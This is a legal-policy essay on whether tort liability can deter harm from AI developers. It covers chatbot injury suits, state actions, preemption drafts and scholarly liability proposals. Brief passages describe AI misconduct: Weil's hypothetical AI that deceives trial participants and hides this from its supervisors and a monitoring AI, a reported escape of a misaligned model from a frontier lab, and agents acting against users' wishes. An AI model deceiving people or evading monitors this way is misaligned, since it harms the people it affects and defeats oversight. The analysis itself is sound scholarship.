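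Injured people must share a bankrupt company's assets with its other creditors. They normally rank with ordinary unsecured creditors, behind lenders who hold collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy itself. Suppose the company's other debts were $50 million, injury claims added $100 million, and everyone ranked equally. Each creditor would get about 30 cents on the dollar before expenses, and less after them. The $100 million figure is invented because no court has valued the injury claims.

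Claimants have a few other possible sources of compensation. Liability insurance may cover some claims, and Google has the money to pay if a court holds it responsible. A user who has not yet connected an illness with his conversations may be able to argue that the sale does not bind him. General Motors bought its predecessor's assets on similar terms in 2009, but in 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company anyway. The old company knew or should have known of the defect and had not warned them of the sale's effect. A Delaware court does not have to follow that decision.

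The loss of evidence is another difficulty. The company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, who held more than 2.1 million of its American accounts, according to Faisal. This answers an objection from the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia, who opposed a sale of users' private conversations, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. But those conversations are also the best evidence a teenager would have in a lawsuit. If the company deletes them as it winds down, and no court has ordered it to preserve them, the children's privacy will be protected, but some of them will lose their claims for lack of evidence.

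Ramakrishnan's example of a judgment-proof developer involved a catastrophe costing $200 billion, but Character.AI reached the same position while facing claims from a handful of families. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that its founders had returned to Google in 2024 under a $2.7 billion deal, weeks before Garcia sued. Press reports at the time said much of the money went to shareholders. A founder in that position has little to fear from a judgment against the company, which is one reason Garcia sued the founders personally.

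### The families suing OpenAI

OpenAI can pay far more, so the suits against it are a better test of deterrence. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for signs of self-harm but never ended a conversation. If that is true, their case is much easier under the risk-utility test. OpenAI already had a working detector, so they would only have to show that the benefits of acting on its flags would have outweighed the drawbacks.

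Seven more suits followed in November 2025. California's courts have since grouped many of the cases in one San Francisco proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that a single judge can manage them and the plaintiffs can share evidence. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the families, announced three more suits in October and expects them to join the proceeding.

The newer suits go beyond the facts of Raine's. Mathias Habib was fifteen and, according to his family, had no history of mental illness. They allege that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering and death was freedom. A detector that looks for talk of self-harm might miss such conversations, so his family's most obvious alternative design is a chatbot that does not talk to children. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works survived, but say that months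 of conversation led them into psychosis. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive.

OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may help the company in the epilepsy case, but it should help little against the claim by Habib's family, because their complaint is not about a wrong answer.

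No injury suit against a chatbot developer appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. This is not yet a sign of weak claims, because the tobacco companies went more than thirty years before a jury found against one of them, and social media companies went about four years from the first wave of family suits to the verdict in Los Angeles. Without a verdict, OpenAI has had to guess what a jury would do. If Shavell is right about uncertainty, this may be making the company more careful than a settled rule would.

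### The states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight states used the same lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, seeking restrictions on minors' use of ChatGPT as well as penalties, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026). OpenAI defended its safeguards.

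The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it told parents and the public ChatGPT was safe when it had reason to know otherwise. Most also bring claims about its collection of children's data. Deception is much easier to prove than wrongful death because a state does not need to show that ChatGPT killed anyone or that it is a product. The argument that users knew the risk is also a weak defense, as it was in the fraud cases against tobacco companies.

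Penalties under state consumer-protection laws also tend to grow with use. Arizona and Texas, for example, allow up to $10,000 per violation, and a court may count each person a company misled as a separate violation, so a firm with a hundred times as many users can face a hundred times the penalty.

Oregon has put the largest figure on its claim. It sued OpenAI on November 17 for $2.035 billion, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). That is nearly $480 per resident, almost ten times the maximum value of Meta's settlement per American. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that Oregon also wants stronger safeguards. States usually settle for a fraction of what they ask, but a company that expected every state to win even a tenth of Oregon's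 figure per resident would expect to pay about $16 billion.

Defending eleven separate suits costs OpenAI more than defending one national case would, and OpenAI could lose any of them. The courts could also issue eleven different orders about how ChatGPT must treat teenagers, which would give OpenAI a good reason to seek a national settlement or a federal law that overrides state law.

### What the companies changed

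Both companies changed their products after families sued them, sometimes within days.

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI shows a suicide hotline to users who mention self-harm and tightens limits for minors | Garcia sued that week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for users under 18 | Two Texas families sued that week |
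| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raines sued in August; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into chatbots and children |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 | More families sued in September; senators proposed banning AI companions for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages from their behavior | Seven families and users sued in November; a California law on companion chatbots took effect |
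| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, the model at the center of many suits, from ChatGPT | The same suits; OpenAI said that very few people still chose it |

The suits deserve some of the credit. The Raines asked the court to order parental controls and age checks, and OpenAI announced the controls a week after they sued. OpenAI may already have been preparing them, but the timing suggests that the suit at least determined when they would appear.

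The effect of the suits is much harder to separate from that of the publicity and political pressure that came with them. When Character.AI announced that it would close open-ended chat to teenagers, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. The announcement came one day after the senators proposed their ban. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, two months after Reuters published internal rules that had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. Meta's experience suggests that bad publicity can produce much the same change without a family's suit over a chatbot, although the comparison is imperfect because Meta was a defendant in the social media cases.

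Garcia and the Raines were a large part of that publicity. Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia both testified to a Senate committee in September 2025, and reporters got much of what they knew about the two boys' conversations from the families' complaints. This episode fits well with Goldberg and Zipursky's point that lawsuits give information to the press and regulators. Polinsky and Shavell could reply that the episode shows the effect of information and that money played no visible part, since no court had ordered either company to pay.

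Most of the changes are also aimed at minors. Parental controls help only children whose parents know about the account and turn the controls on. Age estimates do nothing for adults such as Hill and Works. Character.AI adopted the strongest measure in the table when it closed open-ended chat to teenagers. According to Giella, the company described this as more conservative than its peers' measures. Character.AI was bankrupt within a year, which may have made competitors reluctant to follow.

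### Harm that no one has sued over

Some of the suits do concern violence against strangers. In the suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, and OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned, Law360 reports. None of the suits described here concerns the kind of disaster that frontier safety laws address, such as a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid.

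This limit comes from tort law as much as from these plaintiffs, because someone usually has to be hurt before anyone can sue for damages. Developers can learn from the Raine case roughly what a teenager's death may cost them, but they can't learn what a catastrophe would cost until one happens. The largest developers would then face the same problem as Character.AI, with more money but far more claimants.

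Lawsuits over smaller harms might still help if they improved general safety. Some precautions overlap, since a system that detects suicidal users can share staff and software with one that detects people trying to culture a virus. But age checks would not contain a computer worm, and a safety team working on parental controls has less time to test for dangerous abilities.

The states have come closest to this subject. In their October complaints, they warn of AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But the states mostly allege that OpenAI described its products as safer than they were. A developer could avoid that charge by testing its agents more carefully or, more cheaply,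 by making fewer claims about them.

### California's AB 316

Since January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a common-law tort claim, the injured person still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else.

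Few defendants have tried the argument that AB 316 forbids. Air Canada came close in the Moffatt case, where the tribunal took it to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the idea remarkable. Defendants would be more tempted to make the argument about agents. If a company asks an agent to tidy its records and the agent deletes a customer's files, the developer cannot argue in a California court that the agent's decision relieves it of responsibility. But it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the decision, which may help it nearly as much in a negligence case.

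By the reasoning of *Larsen*, wide use should gradually weaken that second argument, especially since the developer will have records of similar failures.

### Drafts in Congress

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft for comment in June. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also absorb the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

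On that wording, ordinary tort claims would probably survive, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI development. The Supreme Court has also read the word "law" narrowly in a preemption case. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man whose wife fell from a boat and was killed by its propeller argued that the motor needed a guard. A federal statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from federal rules. The Court held unanimously that this phrase did not cover common-law claims. Some of the claims in *Cipollone* failed because the cigarette labeling act used the broader word "requirement."

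A state law that made developers strictly liable for training a dangerous model would be more vulnerable to preemption, since a court could easily decide that it specifically regulates development. The draft could therefore preserve existing tort law while preventing states from strengthening it for three years.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a draft Senate bill would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block a model's release, and override state AI laws. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating its terms in September and had published no text.

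Its effect on tort claims depends on choices the senators had not announced. A federal duty of care would help plaintiffs if they could sue for a breach of it, or at least use the breach as evidence of negligence. It would hurt them if only the government could enforce it and the override displaced state negligence law. The power to block a release could matter even without an express override, because a developer whose model the government had examined and allowed would argue that a jury cannot find the release negligent. Medical device makers won a similar argument in *Riegel*, but their statute expressly barred different state requirements. *Williamson* shows that courts do not accept the argument merely because a regulator permitted a choice.

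Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, is narrower. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the government could block a model only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage, and independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically. The reported terms cover government action before a release but not lawsuits by injured people afterward, in which an evaluator's findings could help either side.

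The draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Whether the new version preserves tort claims will depend on that passage, particularly on whether it covers "laws" or "requirements." None of the three drafts appears to have become law by early December 2026.

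### Whether protection is following use

Although the drafts superficially resemble the protection that vaccine makers won once nearly every child depended on their product, Congress was already trying to override state AI laws in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about half as many users as it has now. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws that May, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The proposed freeze has since shrunk to three years, and the House draft limits it to laws on development. If wide use were winning developers protection, one would expect the proposals to have grown longer and broader.

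No large developer has credibly threatened to withdraw its models because of lawsuits. Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws complain mainly about having to follow fifty sets of rules and about competition with China. Neither complaint depends much on how many people use AI.

The drafts also offer AI developers less protection than vaccine or gun makers received. As reported, none of them would clearly stop a family from suing over a death, and the House and Senate drafts would impose new duties. Other proposals in Congress would do more for injured people, including the AI LEAD Act, which would let them bring products liability claims against AI developers under federal law.

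The evidence from 2026 therefore better supports the view that liability strengthens as a technology spreads than the view that lawmakers protect what society relies on. Lawsuits have multiplied, families are sharing evidence, and states have joined in. That could change with little public debate, because a clause that broadly overrides state law in a bill about bioweapons might also block a claim over a teenager's death. Congress broadened the cigarette labeling act in 1969, and smokers did not learn for certain which claims it barred until 1992.

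## What this implies for liability-based frontier AI proposals

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Experts think American law may not cover AI agents that go rogue, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts conflicts over who pays. Most advocates of liability want something stronger than existing law. Their proposals differ in how well they would work as AI spreads, and in whether they could address a disaster whose damages exceed the developer's assets.

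### Weil: paying for near misses

Strict liability cannot make a developer pay in full for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants very ill. The jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average damage of $1 trillion.

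| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 100 participants × $100,000 | $10 million |
| Expected cost of the catastrophe | 0.2 percent × $1 trillion | $2 billion |
| Punitive damages for each participant | $2 billion ÷ 100 | $20 million |
| Total bill | $10 million + $2 billion | $2.01 billion |

Existing law would block most of this award. Courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. He wants courts or legislatures to drop that requirement, but neither can override the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and this one is 200 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, less than 5 percent of what the formula produces. In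 *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. A developer would argue that this rule also bars an award based on danger to the whole public.

The formula also undercharges a developer that thinks a small accident is unlikely. Suppose the developer sees a one-in-ten chance that its system will fail in a minor, provable way. Its expected punitive damages are then $200 million, although it imposes $2 billion of risk on the public. Closing the gap would take a $20 billion award, which would bankrupt a developer with $5 billion. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if such minor failures are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways of preventing small harms do little to prevent large ones.

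A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. If it chose 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall by $1.8 billion. Weil replies that regulators face the same uncertainty and have to act earlier, before they can learn from a failure. This is a good reply, but a regulator can often manage with a rougher estimate because it only has to decide whether a safeguard is worth requiring, whereas the jury's estimate directly determines the award.

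Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer would pay for risk from the day it deployed a model, and an insurer with its own money at stake would examine the model first. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital from investors to insure itself could not deploy the model. Weil admits that this requirement is partly regulation.

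He sees other limits to liability. Developers may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for foreign governments, and some harms are too indirect for any court to trace. For example, if Meta published a model that helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out an unsafe model to stay ahead, nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for the result. He therefore thinks published models may need direct regulation.

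### Ramakrishnan: negligence, and regulation before release

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make carelessness easier to prove. When a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or clearly defies legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury with no other evidence of carelessness. One suit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a psychotic man's belief that his mother was conspiring to kill him, and that he then killed her. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs in such cases to eventually find evidence of carelessness anyway, but the cost of finding it lowers the settlements they can get. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove that it was careful.

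He would also widen the developer's duty of care, so that a shopper defrauded by an AI sales agent would have a claim. Unlike products liability, these rules would cover models that a company uses only internally, stolen models and models that anyone can download.

As a model spreads, a harmful incident becomes weaker evidence that its developer was careless, a point Ramakrishnan does not discuss. Suppose a carefully built chatbot encourages a suicide once in 100 million conversations, and a carelessly built one does so once in a million.

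| Conversations | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 percent chance of any such failure | 63 percent chance |
| 1 billion | About 10 failures | About 1,000 failures |

After a million conversations, a single failure is strong evidence that the developer was careless. After a billion, careful and careless developers will both have had failures, so a jury needs to know how many. Only the developer has that number, which is a good argument for the stronger version of these proposals, in which the developer has to prove its care and would therefore have to produce its failure rate.

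In the suits Ramakrishnan has examined, every developer has argued that it took reasonable precautions, and none has argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. These cases will therefore depend largely on what precautions are reasonable, and developers will cite one another's practices.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because of insolvency. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can choose between a release with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. Its lawyers could also tell executives that following or exceeding best practice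 offers some protection from ruin, which they could not say under strict liability.

This incentive is still limited by what the developer owns. Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule is enough. He wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models, including before release.

### The gap-filler view

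Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should have a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until serious regulation arrives. Tort law cannot adequately deal with very large harms, its doctrines may develop more slowly than the technology, and some developers will misjudge their risks and press ahead anyway.

Weil objects that regulators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules can make companies adopt established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for better methods. But searching for dangers also creates evidence for plaintiffs, which can make it cheaper not to look, as in the earlier example of the $500,000 test.

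The gap-filler view depends on regulation eventually arriving. If the administration's preference for lawsuits prevails, ordinary tort law will have to provide most of the deterrence, without the regulation that van der Merwe and colleagues expected or the insurance and punitive damages that Weil wants.

### Bills for injured people

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a statement from Hawley's office, quotes Durbin as saying the bill would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind."

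Plaintiffs in design cases would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable." A court could infer a defect if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. "Design" includes unexpected skills that appear in a model, so a developer could not easily argue that nobody had designed them. The bill would also cover financial loss and emotional distress, for which negligence law often gives no remedy. It would void license terms that waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability.

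These provisions would remove several barriers that protected software companies, although the AI LEAD Act might not have helped Delta. Its definitions of harm and of a claimant cover companies, but its enforcement section lets only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue. A company that lost money might have to depend on an attorney general to bring its case.

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released her own draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which concerns harms caused by AI agents, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties have the fewest other ways to protect themselves. The Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat released a framework for catastrophic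 AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed harsher liability for hacking. Their bill would make developers and operators of AI agents liable under both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley's call for new AI regulations puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

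The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written model bills for states. Its *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) lists factors for deciding whether a model is defective. According to the institute's summary (2026), the developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

The other, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The definition covers 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model could owe the full damages, while companies that only use the model would owe nothing. A developer that published a model's weights (the numbers that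 let anyone run it) would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

### How the proposals hold up

"Holds" means that the pressure on developers would remain after the change named in the column heading. The CLAIM Act is left out because it is still a discussion draft whose terms may change.

| Proposal | AI becomes common | Courts defer to custom | People get used to the risk | Congress protects developers | Harm exceeds the developer's assets |
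|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | Holds only by statute | Holds | Mostly holds | Exposed | Insurance helps, up to the policy's limit |
| Ramakrishnan | Holds | Partly exposed | Mostly holds | Exposed | Depends on regulation |
| Gap-filler view | Holds | Partly exposed | Partly exposed | Exposed | Depends on regulation |
| AI LEAD Act | Holds | Partly exposed | Exposed for adults' warning claims | State claims survive repeal | Business using the model may pay |
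| ARCH Act | Holds | Holds | Holds | Exposed | No insurance required |

Strict liability depends on frontier AI staying uncommon only when judges create it. Weil argues for liability but wants legislatures to settle the rules early rather than leave them to judges. The ARCH Act would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so a court would not need to ask whether they were in common usage.

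Liability under the ARCH Act could even grow as a model spreads. A developer can reach the bill's threshold of 100 deaths through one event or through the combined operation of its models over twelve months. With a billion users, a developer would reach it if its models caused the death of one user in 10 million. A smaller developer with the same conduct and equally safe models would owe nothing under the bill if those models caused 99 deaths. The bill was written for disasters, but it could thus make the largest developers strictly liable for ordinary chatbot deaths.

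Custom matters most where the plaintiff has to prove carelessness. The argument Ramakrishnan would have company lawyers make, that following best practice offers protection, also lets an industry's habits set the standard. Courts can limit this by treating custom only as evidence, as they usually do. Some state bills would favor the industry more. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that these bills offer safe harbors to companies that follow frameworks such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

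The AI LEAD Act would weaken as AI's dangers became familiar, because developers would not have to warn about a danger that was open and obvious to an ordinary user. Common knowledge would help them much as it helped cigarette makers. The bill presumes that dangers are not obvious to anyone under 18, which would help families like the Raines. Its defect claim borrows the phrase "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" from section 402A, so a court could read the old exemption for good tobacco into the bill. The drafters could prevent this with one sentence.

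When the inference Ramakrishnan proposes rests on criminal law, it is less likely to weaken as people get used to AI. People may come to expect less accuracy from a chatbot, but a sales agent that defrauds a shopper is just as fraudulent if others have done the same.

Congress could undo any of these proposals, so the important difference between them is which claims plaintiffs would have left. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states give stronger protection, so people could still sue under state law if a later Congress repealed it. The ARCH Act would be state law, so a federal ban on state rules about developing models, such as the one in the House draft, could block it before it was ever used. Congress has usually left judge-made negligence law in place when overriding other state rules, but the vaccine and gun laws show that it can remove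 those claims too.

The AI LEAD Act would let a victim collect from the business that used the model if the developer could not pay. This would give businesses a reason to buy from developers that could pay damages, but it could ruin a small firm that had no way to test the model. The provision would not have helped Character.AI's users, because that company both built and ran its chatbots.

### Who should pay for the benefits

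Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, although the developer receives only part of the benefit. In a hypothetical example, a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers are worth a total of $10 million a year, of which the developer earns $1 million, and a few people misuse them and cause $3 million of harm.

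| In millions of dollars a year | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Society's gain | 7 | 0 |
| Developer's gain under negligence, if answering is reasonable | 1 | 0 |
| Developer's gain under strict liability | −2 | 0 |
| Strict liability with a general subsidy of 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict liability with a subsidy of 3 for these answers only | 1 | 0 |

Under strict liability, the developer would make the model refuse. Ramakrishnan quotes Shavell's answer, that "the combined use of strict liability and subsidies" is correct in principle. Weil agrees, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies. He argues that letting developers avoid paying for harm is also a subsidy, and that it is badly targeted.

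The fourth line quantifies Ramakrishnan's objection that a general subsidy leaves the developer better off refusing. Only the subsidy in the last line changes the developer's choice, and it requires an official to know what this particular kind of answer is worth. Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators would create such a scheme or that anyone could run it well. Courts could instead pay the subsidy afterward, case by case, but the government would then in effect be compensating victims, and he sees little reason to make them win a lawsuit first.

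Courts have accepted a related argument. They have generally refused to hold the maker of a sound part strictly liable for someone else's defective product, partly because no insurer could predict every product that might contain the part. A general-purpose model can go into even more products. Ramakrishnan also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to rob a digital wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should owe the victim damages merely because its model taught the thief.

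An older answer comes from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), in which an English judge wrote that if a dangerous machine cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it does, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed." In Shavell's model, the developer would charge more for the risky answers, and users who valued them enough would pay. This pricing works for blasting, where the contractor quotes a price for each job, but it works poorly for a chatbot with free users or a flat monthly fee, because the developer has no simple way to add the risk of one answer to its price. Ramakrishnan therefore has the better argument for this kind of product.

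Weil's argument is stronger where the developer can reduce the harm without refusing to answer. Suppose a monitoring system costing $300,000 would prevent $2.5 million of the $3 million of harm. A strictly liable developer earning $1 million would keep $200,000 after buying the system and paying $500,000 in damages. It would install the system even if no plaintiff could have proved that it should. Under negligence it might not, since the plaintiff would have to identify the precaution and show that it was worth its cost. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how often such precautions exist, which nobody has measured for frontier models.

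Ramakrishnan thinks his argument will get stronger as capable models become more common. Suppose attackers can choose among five equally good models and do $100 million of damage a year. A sixth developer releases a similar model, and a sixth of the attackers switch to it. The release adds no damage, but under strict liability the sixth developer would owe about $17 million. Under negligence, a jury could consider that the attackers already had similar models, and that defenders would benefit from another one.

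That reasoning is sound for one developer but dangerous as a rule for all six. If courts accepted the defense, each developer could point to the other five, and none would pay any of the $100 million or have a reason to make its model harder to misuse, even though together they had spread the danger. Jurors could avoid this by asking whether the developer had left out safeguards that would have been reasonable for every developer to use.

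The history of vaccines partly supports Ramakrishnan, since liability helped drive useful products off the market. But strict liability was not necessary for that result, because the suits were largely over harm the vaccine had not caused. He acknowledges that negligence liability can also discourage useful products, through mistaken verdicts and legal costs. He proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless.

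A compromise would apply strict liability only to dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new virus. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundaries would be hard to draw. An AI system that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether a system that finds flaws in complicated software does, or one that finds them in simple software. These systems differ in how much harm to expect, which courts already consider under negligence. The ARCH Act mostly avoids this problem by basing liability on the harm that occurred, but it also adds up small harms over a year, which brings back much of what Ramakrishnan objects to.

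### Ball's objections

Dean Ball doubts that tort law is a sensible way to make AI policy. Judges and juries without technical training decide what was reasonable case by case, after the harm has happened, and fifty states can reach different answers, so a developer may learn what the law required only when it loses a case. In 2025 he proposed that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify frontier developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability for their customers' misuse of the models.

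The complaint about uncertainty is fair, though uncertainty can also make a firm more careful than a clear rule would, as Shavell suspects. Ball's solution would make a certifier's standard nearly decisive, which is when a careless industry can pull the standard down. Certifiers would have a reason to be lenient because they would compete for developers' business, and the arrangement would depend on the government to stop them. Most of the people who gave up their claims would be third parties with no say in choosing the certifier.

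His proposal has an advantage over lawsuits because a certifier can examine a model before it hurts anyone. Lawmakers could keep that advantage without the immunity by letting a developer use its certificate as evidence of care. The developer would still have a reason to volunteer for certification, but a plaintiff could show that the certifier had missed something obvious.

### Why older industries are a poor guide to catastrophe

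Cars, tobacco, drugs and software have injured many people over a long time. Courts made carmakers plan for crashes only after decades of road deaths, and Merck withdrew Vioxx only after millions of people had taken it. In these industries, early victims supplied the evidence for later cases, and companies could still change their products while most of their customers were unharmed.

There may be no such second chance after a catastrophe. The first victims of an engineered virus might number in the millions, and the developer would be bankrupt before any court had settled what reasonable care required. The danger also need not grow with the number of users, since one person with a stolen model could cause a catastrophe, as could a model that no customer had ever used. Ramakrishnan reports that a misaligned model has escaped from a frontier company, where staff had been using it internally,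 and caused mischief outside, the first known case of its kind.

Incidents like this are the warnings Weil relies on, but an incident leads to punitive damages only if it injures someone who sues. An escaped model that does no measurable damage may be very good evidence of danger without giving anyone a legal claim. A regulator could act on that evidence, which is a reason to want one even if every reform to tort law succeeded.

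The four industries are a better guide to the politics. A company that causes a disaster will have little support in Congress, but after a near miss its competitors and customers may want protection from the resulting lawsuits. Nuclear builders won protection before any accident happened, by pointing to how large one might be.

### Drafting against weakening

A legislature that wanted liability to remain effective as AI becomes common would base strict liability on the severity of the danger and state that common usage is no defense. The ARCH Act nearly does this. Such a law should also count deaths per event, or in proportion to use, so that growth in use alone does not make a developer liable.

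The law should let juries consider custom without letting it decide the case. The AI LEAD Act already treats regulatory compliance this way, since a court could consider a developer's compliance but still find the product defective. The same wording could apply to industry standards and certificates.

A clause that saves tort claims should name them. According to Hujber, the House draft on AI development would preserve common-law remedies and laws of general application. That is clearer than most such clauses, but it may not be enough. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court blocked a claim that conflicted with a regulator's plan, even though the motor vehicle safety law also preserved common-law liability. Congress could prevent this by adding that a verdict against a developer does not conflict with federal law merely because an agency examined or allowed the model.

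Insurance would do the most to address insolvency, because it would put more money at stake than the developer owns. Applying Ramakrishnan's three safety programs to a developer with $5 billion and a possible $200 billion catastrophe shows how much coverage is needed. This assumes that the developer is strictly liable and that insurers can see which program it has chosen and price the policy accurately.

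| Assets plus insurance | Program that costs the developer least |
|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | None |
| $1 billion to $8 billion | Basic, at $10 million |
| $8 billion to $37.5 billion | Advanced, at $50 million |
| Over $37.5 billion | Comprehensive, at $200 million |

An insurance policy of about $33 billion on top of the developer's own $5 billion would be enough to make the comprehensive program worth buying, although it would leave most victims without full compensation.

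Insurers offer nothing close to that. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. The next month it reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, has offered optional wording that removes injuries involving generative AI from general liability policies. If an insurer adopts it, a business has no cover under that policy for harm from a chatbot, even if the business only bought access to someone else's model.

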